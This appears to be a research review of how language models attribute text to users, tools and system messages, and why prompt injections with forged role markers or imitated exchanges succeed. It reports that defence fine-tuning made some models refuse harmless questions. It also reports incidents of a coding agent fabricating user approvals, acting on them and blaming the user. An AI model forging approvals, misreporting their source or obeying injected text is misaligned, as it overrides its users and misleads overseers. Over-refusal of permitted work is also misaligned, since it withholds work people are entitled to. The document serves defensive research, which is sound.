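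The boundary experiment puts two conflicting instructions either in one message or in separate ones. In one scenario, the task is to write values into a service's configuration file. The user asks for backticks around every value, but a saved note from an earlier session specifies straight double quotes. The model receives these parts in four layouts.

| Layout | What the model receives |
|---|---|
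| One message, user's line first | One user message: backticks, then the note asking for double quotes, then the task |
| One message, note first | One user message: the note, then backticks, then the task |
| Separate messages, user's line first | Three user messages: backticks; the note; the task |
| Separate messages, note first | Three user messages: the note; backticks; the task |

Every message has the role "user", so separating the parts adds boundaries without changing the role. Using both orders cancels out other preferences. For example, a model that always chose backticks would follow the first line in exactly half of its replies.

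Across 270 scenarios, models followed the first line in 72–95% of decided replies when both lines were in one message, and in 23–63% when they were in separate messages. Separating the lines lowered the first line's share in all 26 configurations, by 20 to 61 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the share fell from 87% to 34%, so the model usually followed the second line instead. On gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 75% to 53%.

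Splitting the message also separates the two lines from the task, which could account for some of the change. But in another experiment, where both conflicting lines were in the system message and the task was in a separate message, models still followed the first line 64–89% of the time.

These results count against the strictest version of the position view. If order alone decided which instruction counts, boundaries between the same lines in the same order would make no difference. The models evidently detect the boundary, and it changes how order affects their responses. Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may treat a line after the task as a correction. On Qwen 3, the later line's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task. The experiment does not show which part of the boundary matters, because the template adds the special tokens, role name and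 line breaks together.

### A change of language

If models always separated messages perfectly by their markers, writing the messages in different languages should not help. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, found that it helps slightly. They gave 13 models conflicting instructions in six languages and measured how much of a model's normal score survived when a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one:

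compliance = score with the conflict ÷ score without it.

Compliance was 3.0 points higher on average when the two instructions were in different languages, and 12 of the 13 models showed a gain. Most of the average gain came from conflicts between a user and a tool, where compliance rose from about 56% to 62%. In conflicts involving the system message, the gain was between 1 and 2 points.

Which languages were used often mattered more than whether the language changed. Compliance was 66% with an English system message and a Hindi tool result, 51% with the languages reversed, and 57% with both in Hindi. Moon and colleagues propose that a change of language helps models keep the two instructions apart, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not examine the models' activations.

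### Where the model families differ

The influence of order varies widely between model families. Laddha and colleagues put instructions from a user, a tool result and a saved note in separate messages and compared them in both orders. They also tested a developer's instruction, placed first in the system message, against a later instruction from one of the other sources. For gpt-oss, whose chat format has a separate developer role, they put the developer's instruction in a developer message instead.

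| Family | Later instruction wins, no developer involved | Developer's instruction wins when first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 followed a developer's opening instruction less often than an early instruction from the other sources, so the system role gave it no apparent advantage. The gpt-oss models usually followed the developer, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained them to rank developer messages above user messages.

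The gpt-oss result needs qualifying because these models took no action in 18–23% of their replies, often asking for missing information instead. Across all usable replies, gpt-oss-120b followed the developer's opening instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%, compared with about 30% for Qwen3.5-122B. The model families also differ in chat format and the software used to run them, so training may not explain the whole difference.

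Some Qwen models can rank instructions when the ranking is spelled out. In another experiment, each of two user messages had a priority number, and the system message gave precedence to the lower number. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed this rule in 98.5% of decided replies, although it followed a developer's opening instruction in only 35%.

### When the system message does worse than a label

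Laddha and colleagues also compared the system role with a plain label. In one scenario, the task is to produce a coverage report for a billing library. The repository's configuration names one measuring tool and a saved note names another. The configuration line appears either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label and wording.

The table shows the share of decided replies that followed the developer-side line. The first four percentage columns cover all task types. The last column shows the change in that share from using the real system message instead of a labelled user message, only for cases where the line comes first and the task is to call a tool or write a file.

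| Model | System message, first | Labelled user message, first | System message, last | Labelled user message, last | Change in tool and file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 9.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% | −30.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.4% | 62.7% | −6.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning | 42.3% | 47.1% | not possible | 60.1% | −12.1 points |
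| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9% | 67.9% | 87.6% | 54.2% | −14.2 points |

In tool and file tasks, the system message did worse than the labelled user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. Under the instruction hierarchy, it should have done better. One possible cause is that chat templates put tool descriptions in the system or developer turn. A policy in the real system message therefore sits beside those descriptions, while a policy in the labelled user message comes after them. No configuration showed a clear drop on formatting tasks, which need no tools of their own.

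Tool descriptions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tasks about the order of steps, or about whether to carry out a restricted action, also come with tools. In those tasks, the gpt-oss models followed the real developer message 19 to 26 points more often than the labelled text.

The clearest evidence that a role can matter independently of position also comes from gpt-oss. When the policy came last, the real developer message won 88% of the time, while the same labelled text won 54–63%. On Qwen 3, moving the system message to the end raised its success rate by 20 to 48 points, but it still won most decided replies in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template does not accept a late system message.

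Most of these instructions were a single line. In 50 scenarios, the researchers placed them inside realistic text, such as a system prompt of about 200 words. The rate at which gpt-oss followed the developer's opening instruction then fell from 76% to 46% on the smaller model and from 85% to 70% on the larger one.

### Position inside the model

Ye and colleagues looked for an effect of position in the activations of gpt-oss-20b, using their role probes, which were trained so that position gave no clue to the role. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100.

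Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The real system message scored about 5%, roughly the same as the untagged text just before it. Even when the system message came first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next. Ye and colleagues suggest this explains why long system prompts lose priority, and found that the balance of system and user scores partly predicts which instruction the model follows.

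The explanation may not extend to developers' instructions. In gpt-oss, the system message normally holds the model's identity, the date and the reasoning setting, and the developer message holds the developer's instructions. Laddha and colleagues found that a late developer message usually won on gpt-oss, so the model can give priority to text that scores low as system text. A system message in the middle of shuffled, untagged text also doesn't occur in normal use. Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss and note that training on system messages varies between models.

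### Formatting conflicts and safety

A model that follows a later request for double quotes may not follow a later request to send out private data. Laddha and colleagues chose equally reasonable options, so the model had no reason to reject either. Even the tasks about refusing involved harmless actions in a test environment. Some of the behaviour may also be sensible, since a user may change a formatting request halfway through a conversation, and an agent that reads a configuration file usually should apply its settings.

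Safety training can lead a model to decline a harmful instruction regardless of its position. A model that follows the developer's formatting rules may also give way to an attack written to defeat the developer's rules. In Moon and colleagues' results for six representative models, compliance averaged about 71% on formatting rules and 49% on an access-control task with hostile messages. The two tasks are scored differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of hostility alone, but it is a reason not to estimate a model's security from its formatting choices.

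## The view that models mix cues and training sets the mixture

Special tokens, style and order each affect some models far more than others. For example, encoding forged markers as ordinary tokens made a large difference on Llama-3.1-8B and little on Qwen3-8B. Such differences are to be expected under an account that Edelman and colleagues proposed in October 2026. In their account, several cues identify the sender almost perfectly in ordinary conversations, so training does not force a model to use any particular one, and each model ends up with its own mixture.

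### Content and structure

Edelman and colleagues divide the cues into content and structure. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message, taken alone or with the rest of the conversation. A short request probably comes from a user, and a block of JSON data probably comes from a tool. These cues work equally well without any markers or role names. Structure cues are the tokens around a message that show where it starts and ends and who sent it.

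Content cues can be nearly perfect because the evidence accumulates from word to word. The two-layer network described earlier, when set to judge by vocabulary, gives each word x the score

ℓ(x) = log(frequency of x in user messages ÷ frequency of x in tool messages).

The score is positive for words typical of users and negative for words typical of tools. Suppose a message contains ten independent words, each twice as frequent in user messages as in tool messages. If a user and a tool were equally likely beforehand, the odds that a user wrote the message are now 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. At those odds, also using the marker would barely improve the model's prediction.

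A model that uses structure can accept only special tokens as the start of a message, or it can accept anything that looks like a header. The table shows which rules identify the sender correctly when software keeps special tokens out of message text.

| Text of the message | Judge by content | Accept any marker | Accept only special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | Right | Right |
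| Another role's wording, no forged markers | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Forged markers, the true role's wording | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Forged markers and another role's wording | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Ordinary training data contain almost nothing but the first row, where all the rules agree.

A network can also blend the rules. In the construction by Edelman and colleagues, the final score is

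(1 − w) × content score + w × role-name score,

where a positive total means a user and a negative total means a tool. They prove that the role name decides the outcome, whatever the wording, once w exceeds 2M/(1 + 2M). Here M is the largest value of ℓ(x), ignoring its sign. If no word is more than three times as frequent in one role as in the other, M is about 1.1 and the threshold is about 0.69. With a smaller w, the proof no longer rules out that strongly typical wording will outweigh the role name.

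Forged markers can also count for something between nothing and a true marker. Let β be the construction's bonus for a true marker and κ its small advantage for each later position. If a forged marker earns only ηβ, a forged role name d tokens after the last true one wins when

κd > β(1 − η).

With β = 10, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the forgery wins if it comes more than 50 tokens later. With η = 1, any later position is enough, and with η = 0, the forgery must come more than 100 tokens later.

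### The "Who Said What" test

To find out which cues released models use, Edelman and colleagues gave them a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. Each snippet was a few tokens long and occurred only once in the conversation. They then compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The test has two versions, each of which removes one kind of cue.

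The version with misleading content uses realistic agent conversations from an Nvidia collection. The researchers put the text of several consecutive messages into a single message without any markers. With the library assistant, for example, one tool result might contain the opening hours, the assistant's answer, the user's next question and whatever followed, up to a second tool result. The researchers then ask the model about a snippet from the middle. If the snippet comes from the user's question, a model that judges by content will deny that it was in a tool result.

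In the version with false structure, random web text fills every message, so the wording gives no information about the sender. The researchers surrounded part of a message with forged markers and role names. They tried several styles of forged marker on each model and reported the most effective.

False structure fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often than false structure did. The comparison uses the best forgery for each model, which favors false structure, so the GPT-5.4 result is more striking. That choice may exaggerate Gemini's weakness to false structure, but it cannot explain why misleading content so rarely fooled the model.

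Edelman and colleagues conclude that models rarely rely on the special tokens alone. They suggest that forgeries worked so well in their agent tests because the injected text had both false markers and the wording of a real exchange, so it misled models that relied on either.

The results are less reliable as a ranking of models. Across the full set, models that resisted one kind of forgery tended to be weaker against the other. But Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question, and that this pattern is probably weaker than it looks. They don't claim that any model uses the same mixture in every context. A model may also use different cues when it answers a question about an old message than when it decides what to do next.

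### A small network trained in three stages

The test shows that mixtures differ but not where they come from. To study their origin, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations between a user, an assistant and a tool. The words have no meaning, and only their frequencies distinguish the four kinds of message: user messages, tool messages, assistant replies to the user and assistant replies to the tool. The transformer can therefore predict a reply well only if it infers whether the user or the tool sent the previous message.

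Training has three stages, modelled on how developers train real assistants.

| Stage | Steps | Conversations | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 | 90% run the messages together with no markers or role names; 10% have role names and markers made of ordinary tokens | All |
| Instruction tuning | 200 | Special tokens and a role name mark every message | The assistant's words |
| Training against imitated content | 400 | As before, but in half the documents some user messages use tool vocabulary or the reverse, while the replies still match the true role | The assistant's words |

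The forged markers are the same ordinary-token markers used in pretraining. In the test with false structure, they make a message seem to end partway through and a message from another role seem to begin, but the vocabulary stays the same. In the test with imitated content, the vocabulary changes and there are no forged markers. A third test combines the two. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the network's next-word probabilities were closer to the right set of reply frequencies than to the wrong one.

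After instruction tuning, the network was almost always right on ordinary conversations and on messages with false structure. It misclassified imitated content, with or without forged markers, as expected of a network that relies on content.

The third stage corrected the errors on imitated content and left accuracy on ordinary conversations high. But on false structure, the network now followed the forged markers it had previously resisted. The combined forgery succeeded only slightly less often than before. The results now matched those of a network that accepts any marker.

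The attention patterns, averaged over 64 training runs, help explain the reversal. Before the third stage, the network ignored the markers and relied almost entirely on nearby words to predict a reply. It therefore resisted false structure because it ignored all structure, not because it had learned to tell true markers from forged ones. After the third stage, it attended to the most recent role name that followed a marker, whether or not the marker was a special token. Networks with three layers gave similar results.

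The third stage made vocabulary an unreliable cue, so the network had to use another. It had learned in pretraining that ordinary-token markers can separate messages. Neither later stage included forged markers, so accepting any marker caused no extra errors in training. Edelman and colleagues argue that this could explain why leading models have become better at resisting many injections but are still vulnerable to text that imitates a whole exchange.

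Some features of the study favour this outcome. Half of the documents in the third stage contain misleading vocabulary, probably far more than in any real training set. Instruction tuning is also short. Longer tuning might have taught the network to use the markers before the third stage began, because the artificial messages can be a single word, and it is hard to tell who sent a one-word message from its vocabulary. This is a guess, because Edelman and colleagues do not report varying the length of the stages.

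### The same training on Qwen3.5-27B

Edelman and colleagues used a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, to test more realistically whether training against one kind of forgery helps against the other. They fine-tuned two copies to answer "Who Said What" questions about simulated agent tasks. One copy was trained on three forgeries that used misleading content, and the other on four that used forged markers. The test used new tasks, a new wording of the question and forgeries that were in neither copy's training data. The table gives the share of correct answers.

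| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist completely the kind of forgery it was trained on, including versions it hadn't seen. Training on forged markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content helped against only a few of the forged formats, which did not include Qwen's own.

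The copy trained on forged markers is the more informative case. It must have learned something narrower than the rule that only special tokens start a message, perhaps to disregard marker-like text inside a tool result. It was right on seven marker formats that were absent from its training, which is consistent with the rule, but it made errors on misleading content. A model that applied the rule would have been right there too, because those messages have no markers inside them.

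*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a mechanism that could explain this. If a model contains several policies and the input determines which one it uses, training may change which policy it uses without changing the policies themselves. Fine-tuning Qwen on forged markers may have changed how it responds to such markers but not how it responds to wording. Edelman and colleagues did not examine the model's activations to check this.

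The zeros for the original model mean that either kind of forgery misled it every time. They also show that a model's mixture can give more weight to content without giving less to structure. In both tests, the only evidence of the true sender was that no special token separated the snippet from the rest of the message, and the original model gave this absence too little weight to overcome either cue.

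### Other cases where training chose the cue

Studies of defences against prompt injection independently support this view. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods meant to make models ignore injected instructions. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often the model refused each. The table shows the results on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

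| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In many defence datasets the attack comes late in the prompt, so the models evidently learned to treat late text as a sign of an attack. They also reacted to words that are common in attacks. Inserting one raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, while inserting a comparable technical word did not. Fine-tuning had thus taught the models to use position and content as cues, neither of which depends on who wrote the text.

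In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that models trained against the task-type shortcut relied instead on closeness to the start of the input. Adding training examples with filler before the key instruction reduced that reliance too. But they expect this "find-and-fix" approach to keep uncovering new shortcuts, because the usual prompt format does not distinguish system text from user text strongly enough.

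Theory and experiments on simpler tasks suggest that when several rules fit the training data equally well, the diversity of the data can determine which one a model learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a transformer that could reach perfect training accuracy by relying on position alone, although this fails on sequences with a different layout. It proves that the transformer learns the general rule instead if the training data are diverse enough. If the same holds for chat training, conversations with more varied wording and order would make a model more likely to use the markers as a cue.

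Chance may also affect the mixture. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two grammatical rules equally well. Each configuration was trained from 80 random starting points, and the results on new sentences fell into two groups, depending on which rule the network had learned. The 64 runs by Edelman and colleagues were more uniform, with many individual attention patterns close to the average. Still, two developers who used the same data might get different mixtures.

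### What the account explains about the other views

The mixture account fits the special-token results for Qwen3-8B well. That model responded to the written form of its markers even when they were made of ordinary tokens, as a model that accepts any marker would. The account explains less about Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, where the reserved ids made a large difference. It doesn't predict this difference because it divides cues only into content and structure, which puts true and forged markers in the same category. A low value of η would describe the difference, but the account doesn't explain why η should be low for Llama and high for Qwen3-8B.

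The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of adding a special token at a false boundary, while "Who Said What" measures whether a model detects that one is missing. A model can respond strongly to a special token and still treat a boundary without one as real. Zhan and colleagues also found that chat training strengthened the response to special tokens in all three pairs of base and chat models, which supports the claim that training sets the mixture of cues.

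The two camps disagree less about style than their summaries suggest. Ye and colleagues say in a footnote that their conclusion covers any cue an attacker can control, including position and plain statements about the speaker. They still hold that these cues generally override the tags, which is consistent with both kinds of forgery succeeding on Qwen3.5-27B. But style cannot be the main cue for every model if misleading content hardly ever works on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

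Plain statements about the speaker are hard to classify as either content or structure. Ye and colleagues found that stating that the following text comes from the user works like a header, even though the wording is ordinary.

Position is the hardest of the three to account for. The construction does include a preference for later role names, which resembles Qwen 3 following the later of two messages. But Wang and colleagues found a preference for text near the start of the input when they changed only the position numbers, and the construction has no term that would produce this. It also does not explain why, in the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines inside a single message. Both lines had the same sender, so even perfectly identifying the sender would not determine which line to follow.

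Factors other than training also affect the mixture, because the same model can behave differently with reasoning on and off, as Qwen3-8B did with forged markers. Laddha and colleagues found that reasoning made four of five Qwen 3 models 1 to 13 points more likely to follow a developer's opening instruction, but made five of seven Qwen 3.5 models less likely to follow it. They used different sampling settings with and without reasoning, which may explain part of the change.

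This view has so many adjustable weights that it could describe almost any result after the fact. Its stronger claim is that training a model against one cue shifts it to another cue that stays reliable in the training data, without teaching it the rule that always works. The experiment on Qwen3.5-27B could have contradicted that claim, and the lack of transfer partly supports it. The experiment did not show the shift itself, because the original model already got every forgery of both kinds wrong and could not get worse.

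### From small networks to deployed models

The three-stage study shows that a plausible sequence of training can produce a model that resists imitated content but follows forged markers. It does not show that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash or any other deployed model developed its weaknesses this way, because the study's network has only two layers and a vocabulary without meaning, and the researchers chose which forgeries to leave out of its training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls its own artificial constructions an existence proof, and the term also fits this study.

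For deployed models, the evidence linking these behaviors to training is mostly circumstantial, including for the gpt-oss models' tendency to follow the developer. Outsiders do not know which forgeries OpenAI and Google included when they trained GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they cannot trace the difference between these models to a particular training choice. A direct test would be to train several copies of one large model on data that differs only in its forgeries, and measure how each copy acts in agent tasks. The Qwen3.5-27B experiment comes closest, but it trained and tested the model only on questions about who had written a passage.

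## Whether models misread the source or read it and disobey

When an agent opens an email containing a request for a file and sends the file, it may have mistaken the request for the user's own. It may instead have identified the email as the source and complied anyway, because training had not taught it firmly enough to rank tool output below the user. Ye and colleagues point out that the output looks the same in both cases, so counting successful prompt injections cannot distinguish them. Clearer boundaries would address the first failure, but the second requires the model to give the ranking more weight.

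The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If the model misreads the source | If it reads the source and disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it who sent the request | It names the user | It names the tool |
| Have the user make the same request | It complies about as often as with the injection | It may comply more often |
| Remove the injection's disguise | It complies much less often | It complies about as often |
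| Correct the source in its activations | It stops complying | It still complies |

### Confusion scores as predictors

Ye and colleagues used their role probes to score injected text before the model began its reply. One test paired each of 313 requests once with text in the style of the model's reasoning and once with a reworded version, for 626 attempts. The attack succeeded in 9% of the attempts whose text scored lowest as reasoning and 90% of those whose text scored highest. The other test used 1,000 injections meant to make an agent upload a private file, all with the same command but with different text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest.

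The result from the 626 attempts partly repeats the earlier finding that rewording makes imitations fail. Reworded text scores low, so a probe that could only tell original from reworded text would also predict success. The agent test is more convincing because the command is constant, and userness predicted success even among frames that all attributed the command to the user. The 2% compliance at low userness matters as much as the 70% figure, because a model that often recognised tool text and obeyed it anyway should have complied more often in those cases.

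These are still correlations. A frame that makes a command sound like the user's may also make it sound more official, and the official tone could be what persuades the model. One result from Ye and colleagues counts against persuasion, since imitated reasoning worked about as well with absurd arguments (60%) as with plausible ones (63%).

### Asking the model who sent the text

Edelman and colleagues tested attribution in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using 1,000 conversations per condition. The user quoted part of an earlier message and asked the model whether the user had sent it. Both models attributed every ordinary tool result correctly and misattributed part of every injected one. Edelman and colleagues report that a model misattributed a passage if and only if it came from an injection that had fooled the model.

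We would expect this if models misread the source. But their table has no separate row for failed injections, which would be the best test of the "only if". Also, if the question comes after the model has carried out the request, the wrong answer could be a result of complying rather than its cause, because the model can infer from its own action that the user must have asked for it.

The models' answers about sources were also easy to manipulate. The researchers added a sentence to the injection telling the model how to answer such questions. The injections still worked on both models, but Gemma now misattributed almost none of them and Qwen only 25%. The answers alone would suggest that the models read the source correctly and disobeyed, since they named the tool as the source of a request they had followed. But a probe trained on conversations of random tokens still classified every injection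 as text the model did not treat as tool output. The most likely explanation is that the models still misread the source and gave the answer the added sentence prescribed.

### Comparing the injection with a genuine request

Claude Opus 5 carried out only about 30% of the injected tasks on AgentDojo, but it did so no more often when the user asked for them. Most of its apparent resistance therefore did not depend on the source of the request. Edelman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the success rate for injections by the rate for genuine user requests.

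The ratio was 63% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, 96% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 104% for Opus 5. Each model was tested on more than 100 random pairs of tasks. In the comparison condition, the user requested the second task directly after the agent finished the user's first task.

A ratio near 100% means that the model gave the injected request as much weight as a real one. Misreading would produce this, but so would a model that recognises tool output and doesn't care. Let *u* be the rate at which a model follows user requests, *t* the rate at which it follows requests it recognises as tool output, and *m* the share of injections it misreads. The success rate for injections is then *mu* + (1 − *m*)*t*, and dividing by *u* gives the ratio:

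r = m + (1 − m) × t/u

If Sonnet 5 never obeys text that it recognises as tool output, *t* is zero and its ratio of 0.66 means that it misread 66% of the injections. If it obeys such text half as readily as it obeys the user, the same ratio means that it misread 32% of them. If it obeyed tool output and the user equally, the ratio would be 1 however often it misread the source.

Measuring *t* requires putting the same tasks in a tool result without disguise, a condition the AgentDojo table does not include. The nearest evidence is an agent test by Ye and colleagues, in which a simple fake user command on a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. This suggests *t* is low. However, the command was to upload secrets, and the researchers did not measure how often the agents would do so if the user asked.

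Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler set of 24 tasks. Any task could be either the user's request or the injected one, so injected tasks were no stranger than genuine ones. Injections succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models, and 72.5% on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The format of the tool result also mattered. The main AgentDojo test left injected characters unaltered. Under the benchmark's default format, which escapes some characters (rewrites them so they can't act as formatting), the injections did not succeed on Opus 5. Under another format that also escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio for Opus 5 was 84%. This is evidence for misreading, because punctuation could affect a model's ability to spot a boundary but should not much affect its willingness to obey tools.

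### Predicting which instruction wins

The case for disobedience is stronger when no text is disguised as coming from another source. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then tested each pair the other way round. Without a conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. With a conflict, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

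The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reply to predict which of the two instructions the model would follow. On Llama, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only surface features (the pair of instructions, their phrasing and which one was in the system message) reached 0.80. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93, also well above what surface features could predict.

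The probe learned to predict which message's instruction Llama would follow, not who wrote each instruction, so it doesn't show that Llama knows which instruction has authority and disobeys it. A model that always answers in prose, whoever asks for it, would follow the system message whenever that message contains the request for prose. A probe could predict this from the format of the coming answer and the order of the two instructions, even though the model's choice didn't depend on who wrote them.

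The comparison with surface features does not rule this out. The surface-feature classifier adds separate weights for the pair of instructions and for their arrangement, so it cannot capture a preference for prose, which helps the system message in one arrangement and hurts it in the other. Part of the probe's 17-point advantage could come from such preferences.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also altered Llama's activations at layer 12 while the model wrote, adding the average of the directions from four probes, each trained on a different conflict. The share of coherent replies that followed the system message rose from 0.13 to 0.53. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 0.16, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what controls behaviour.

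The average combines results that differed between conflicts. For two conflicts, over bulleted or numbered lists and over the opening greeting, the alteration favoured the system message in both arrangements, so it must have done more than promote one format. For JSON and verb tense, it worked in one arrangement and had almost no effect in the other, as a simple push towards one kind of output would. Even the list and greeting results do not establish that Llama tracks the speaker, because the system message always came first and "follow the earlier instruction" would have the same effect.

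Another comparison in the study has a similar problem. Llama followed the system message 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first of the same two instructions when both were in a single user message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call such models "anti-hierarchy". Laddha and colleagues object that the comparison adds a message boundary as well as changing the role. In their tests, a boundary alone made models follow the first line less often, so Llama's drop may have nothing to do with the system role.

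Two further studies find that models pick up some information about a conflict without acting on it, but neither measures whether the models identify the source correctly. In one of them, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found that conflicts between system and user showed up more strongly in the models' activations than conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus. However, the models consistently resolved only the social conflicts.

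*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) reports that a probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onwards. Swapping in activations from runs where the model resisted the attack made little difference until the later layers, where it reversed compliance in 77–92% of cases. But the probe was distinguishing attacks from harmless questions, so it could have succeeded by recognising hostile wording. In a separate test with instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the swap worked no better than a random vector of the same size.

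Disobedience is still the more plausible explanation for ordinary conflicts between system and user messages, where the messages are genuine and correctly marked. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, for instance, Qwen3.5-27B could apply explicit priority numbers but usually ignored the developer's opening instruction. It seemed to lack a firm ranking of the roles themselves.

### Misattribution without an attacker

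If models misread sources, they should sometimes do so when nobody is trying to deceive them. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* with six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. The models completed word pairs using either a word the user supplied or one of their own, then had to say whose word it was. When asked immediately, they identified all of their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified about 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38% and 76%, so they credited most of their own words to the user.

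Guessing would give 50%, so this is a strong bias and not just forgetfulness. But deciding who supplied a single word is much harder than recognising a request, and the models did not have to act on their answers.

Reports from deployed agents bear more directly on this question but are harder to verify. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes first-hand, with screenshots, two incidents in Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Claude found five typos in a draft, wrote a message saying that they were intentional and that the draft should go online, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. In the other, Claude asked whether to continue a search for flights and answered its own question as if it were the user.

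Dwyer first suspected the harness, the software that assembles the conversation for the model. If the harness had labelled Claude's text as the user's, Claude would have read the label correctly. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer collected similar cases from other users and noted that people had since reported the problem with other interfaces and models, often in conversations close to the maximum length. These reports make it less likely that a fault in one harness fully explains the problem, but screenshots do not show the token sequence the model received.

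Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes a pattern that more clearly comes from the model. While monitoring training runs in a loop, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. Plain labels like this are common in pretraining text. In a case a commenter added, the user denied writing such a message, and Claude agreed that it had only appeared to come from the user. Claude may have reread the conversation correctly then, or simply accepted the correction.

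The best sign that the problem is real is a July 2026 release note for Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that notifications from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Anthropic gave neither a cause nor a frequency in the note. Harness faults do occur, and Anthropic described one in a 2026 engineering report. The bug repeatedly removed Claude's earlier reasoning from later requests, so Claude continued without a record of why it had acted.

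Two other user reports are weaker evidence because neither rules out a harness fault. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes similar behaviour by Opus 4.7 in the code editor Cursor. According to *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation*, Claude credited the user with results from its own web search. If the search service had placed those results in the user's messages, Claude would have been right to attribute them to the user.

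### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The decisive test is to change only the source a model attributes to a text and see whether its behaviour changes. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different pair of roles, by placing identical text in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the model's own messages from the others. Seven of those models could also report which messages were their own. The other six could not, so a model's activations can contain the right source even when the model can't report it.

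The researchers then edited the activations of six models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which activations for the model's own message differed most from those for the same text in a user message, and replaced the values along those directions with the values from the user message. The models almost entirely stopped identifying the message as their own. The reverse edit made them identify a user's message as their own more often, though the size of the effect varied widely.

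In the most useful test, a number-guessing game, the perceived source of a message controlled what the model did. The message says that its writer has chosen the number, so the model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and make a guess if the user did. The researchers never ask the model who wrote it. Some models could not play reliably even before any edit, but in all nine combinations of model settings and prompt that passed the researchers' checks, at least one edit changed the model's role in the game as predicted. No edit changed it in the opposite direction. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about arithmetic and message content.

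To test this for prompt injection, researchers could edit how a model internally represents the difference between user and tool text. They would find the relevant directions in the model's activations using conversations in which wording gives no clue to the role. They would then run the same task in three forms: as a user request, as a disguised injection, and as an undisguised instruction in a tool result. In the successful injections, they would replace the user-like values along those directions with values from genuine tool output. If the model then complied only as often as it did with the undisguised instruction, misreading the source would explain why the disguised injections had worked more often. If it correctly named the tool as the source but complied as often as before the edit, it would be disobeying.

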